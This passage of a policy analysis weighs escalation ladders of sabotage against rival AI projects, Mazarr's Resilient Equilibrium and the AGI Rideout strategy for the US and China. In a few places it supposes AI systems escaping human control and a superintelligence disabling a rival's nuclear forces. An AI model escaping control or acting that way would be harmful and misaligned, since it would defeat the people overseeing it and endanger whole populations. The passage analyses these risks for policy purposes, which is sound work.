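Suppose a recursion needs 26 weeks, and foreign spies take eight weeks to notice it. The rival then has 18 weeks to act, which is enough for three steps if each takes six weeks to carry out and assess. If the recursion needed only eight weeks, it would be finished when the first report arrived.

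Attacks also delay the project, so the time available for a patient climb depends on more than the speed of the recursion. If a step delays the project by at least six weeks, the project is no closer to completion when the attacker finishes assessing the result. If the delay is only five days, roughly the effect of quadrupling the hardware failures in Meta's Llama 3 run, the project is more than five weeks closer to completion by then. A patient climb is therefore practical only if the mild steps work well. A state that doubted they would work would have good reason to start high, perhaps with a strike on the data center.

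Starting high on the ladder removes most of its benefit, because the developer gets no milder warning and no pause in which to bargain. But a developer facing a slow, predictable climb might try to finish before its rival reached the steps that would stop it. According to Mazarr, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack.

Arnold describes how this could become a spiral. Each government reasons that appearing close to superintelligence would lead its rival to attack, so it had better attack first, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way. Rehman and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state could honestly declare that it would skip the lower steps if a project moved too fast, but its rival would then have reason to fear a missile strike from the outset.

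The obvious remedy is to draw the line earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja think that inspections and other verification could let states enforce earlier limits with wider safety margins. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier still, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Governments can observe both more easily than they can judge what a model can do, and they would have years to bargain. But these limits would also restrict much harmless computing. A rival would have to threaten an attack over a data center that might never run a dangerous project, and the world would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

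### Mutual restraint and resilience

Barnett and Scher, two of Abecassis's colleagues at MIRI, compared a world of mutual sabotage threats with three others. They rated the risk of war as high in that world and medium in one like today's, where governments mostly leave AI companies alone. But they rated the risk of losing control of AI as medium under sabotage threats and high in a world like today's. These are the judgments of two researchers who think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction by default. Someone who accepted their ratings could expect a ladder to make war more likely and still prefer it to an unrestrained race. Barnett and Scher prefer an internationally agreed halt, for which they rate both risks as low, though they admit it would be difficult to achieve.

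Mazarr's alternative keeps AI development going and removes the threats. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They might also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States would learn as much as it could about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and improve its ability to detect misuse and loss of control.
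- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would make its AI industry and its wider society harder to cripple, by dispersing and defending computing, protecting infrastructure and preparing for disasters.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could destroy the other's forces in a first strike, whereas MAIM would keep AI projects permanently exposed to one. He wants to restore that stability by making a first strike pointless.

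His plan assumes that AI advances gradually and that being slightly behind is tolerable. An article in Lawfare makes the same assumption when it argues that AI capabilities will spread quickly and that the competition has no finish line. Brian Jackson of RAND argued in July 2026 that the losers of a sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they were better at managing its risks. In that world, MAIM would add a danger of war for little purpose.

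If superintelligence brings a decisive and lasting advantage, the plan has several problems. A government that expected permanent subjection would probably break its promise not to attack. The two countries could not both avoid falling decisively behind if one suddenly leapt ahead. Dispersing and defending data centers would protect the project the other side feared, and would make it harder for outsiders to shut down if it escaped human control. The plan's aims also conflict somewhat, because Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, each would know less about the other's AI.

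Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change his assessment, but he thinks the resilience he proposes would absorb some of the shock. Hendrycks and Khoja would expect the opposite because they believe a secretive race between well-protected projects would cause panic.

### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, needs no promises from China. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to a breakthrough as well as to an attack. Their strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever happens, and keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

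Rideout would have the United States make American AI more resilient and develop ways to counter the weapons and tactics that a rival's AI makes possible. If both efforts worked, American leaders could believe that their country would survive even if China reached AGI first, so they would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centers. Rideout is meant to reduce the temptation to attack that a ladder tries to manage.

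Rideout works only if the United States can develop countermeasures about as fast as China develops new weapons. It might manage this in a slow transition, especially if its nuclear forces remained secure. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that even a much stronger AI power could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state, which suggests that there may be time to develop countermeasures. But if a superintelligence could design a way to disable those nuclear forces before anybody understood the threat, the United States would lose the deterrent it needs to ride out the breakthrough. Rideout also does little about a Chinese system that escapes control, because American defenses would be dealing with the consequences after they had spread.

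China might also see the strategy differently. If only the United States could survive a rival's breakthrough, China would still fear an American one, and better-protected American data centers would leave China fewer ways to intervene. Rideout reduces both sides' temptation to intervene only if each can survive the other's breakthrough. For that to happen, the United States would have to accept, and perhaps welcome, a China that was equally hard to disarm.

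### What the two governments have said

Several official documents are relevant to whether a declared ladder makes war less likely, but they don't settle it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI first. This is nearly the opposite of a ladder meant to restrain both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that rivals would try to stop such a program instead of accepting the result.

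In late July 2025 the American and Chinese governments published general statements on AI. The American plan was titled *Winning the Race*, while China's called for global cooperation on governing AI. NIPP, an American think tank that works mainly on nuclear policy, criticized both for treating AI like a class of weapons that governments could count and limit. It also argued that China is behind in several important areas and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it catches up. An American president who accepted limits under threat of sabotage would face this criticism at home.

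Mazarr's impression is that neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks in MAIM's terms. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese thinking, he writes, describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, a declaration by either government could alarm a rival that had not been planning sabotage.

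The White House's 2026 cyber strategy lists no graded steps against a rival's AI project. Washington and Beijing could discuss such steps through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, though its stated purpose is more modest. To declare a ladder, each government would have to name the kind of AI research for which it would attack the other, and say whether its own companies would stop doing that research.
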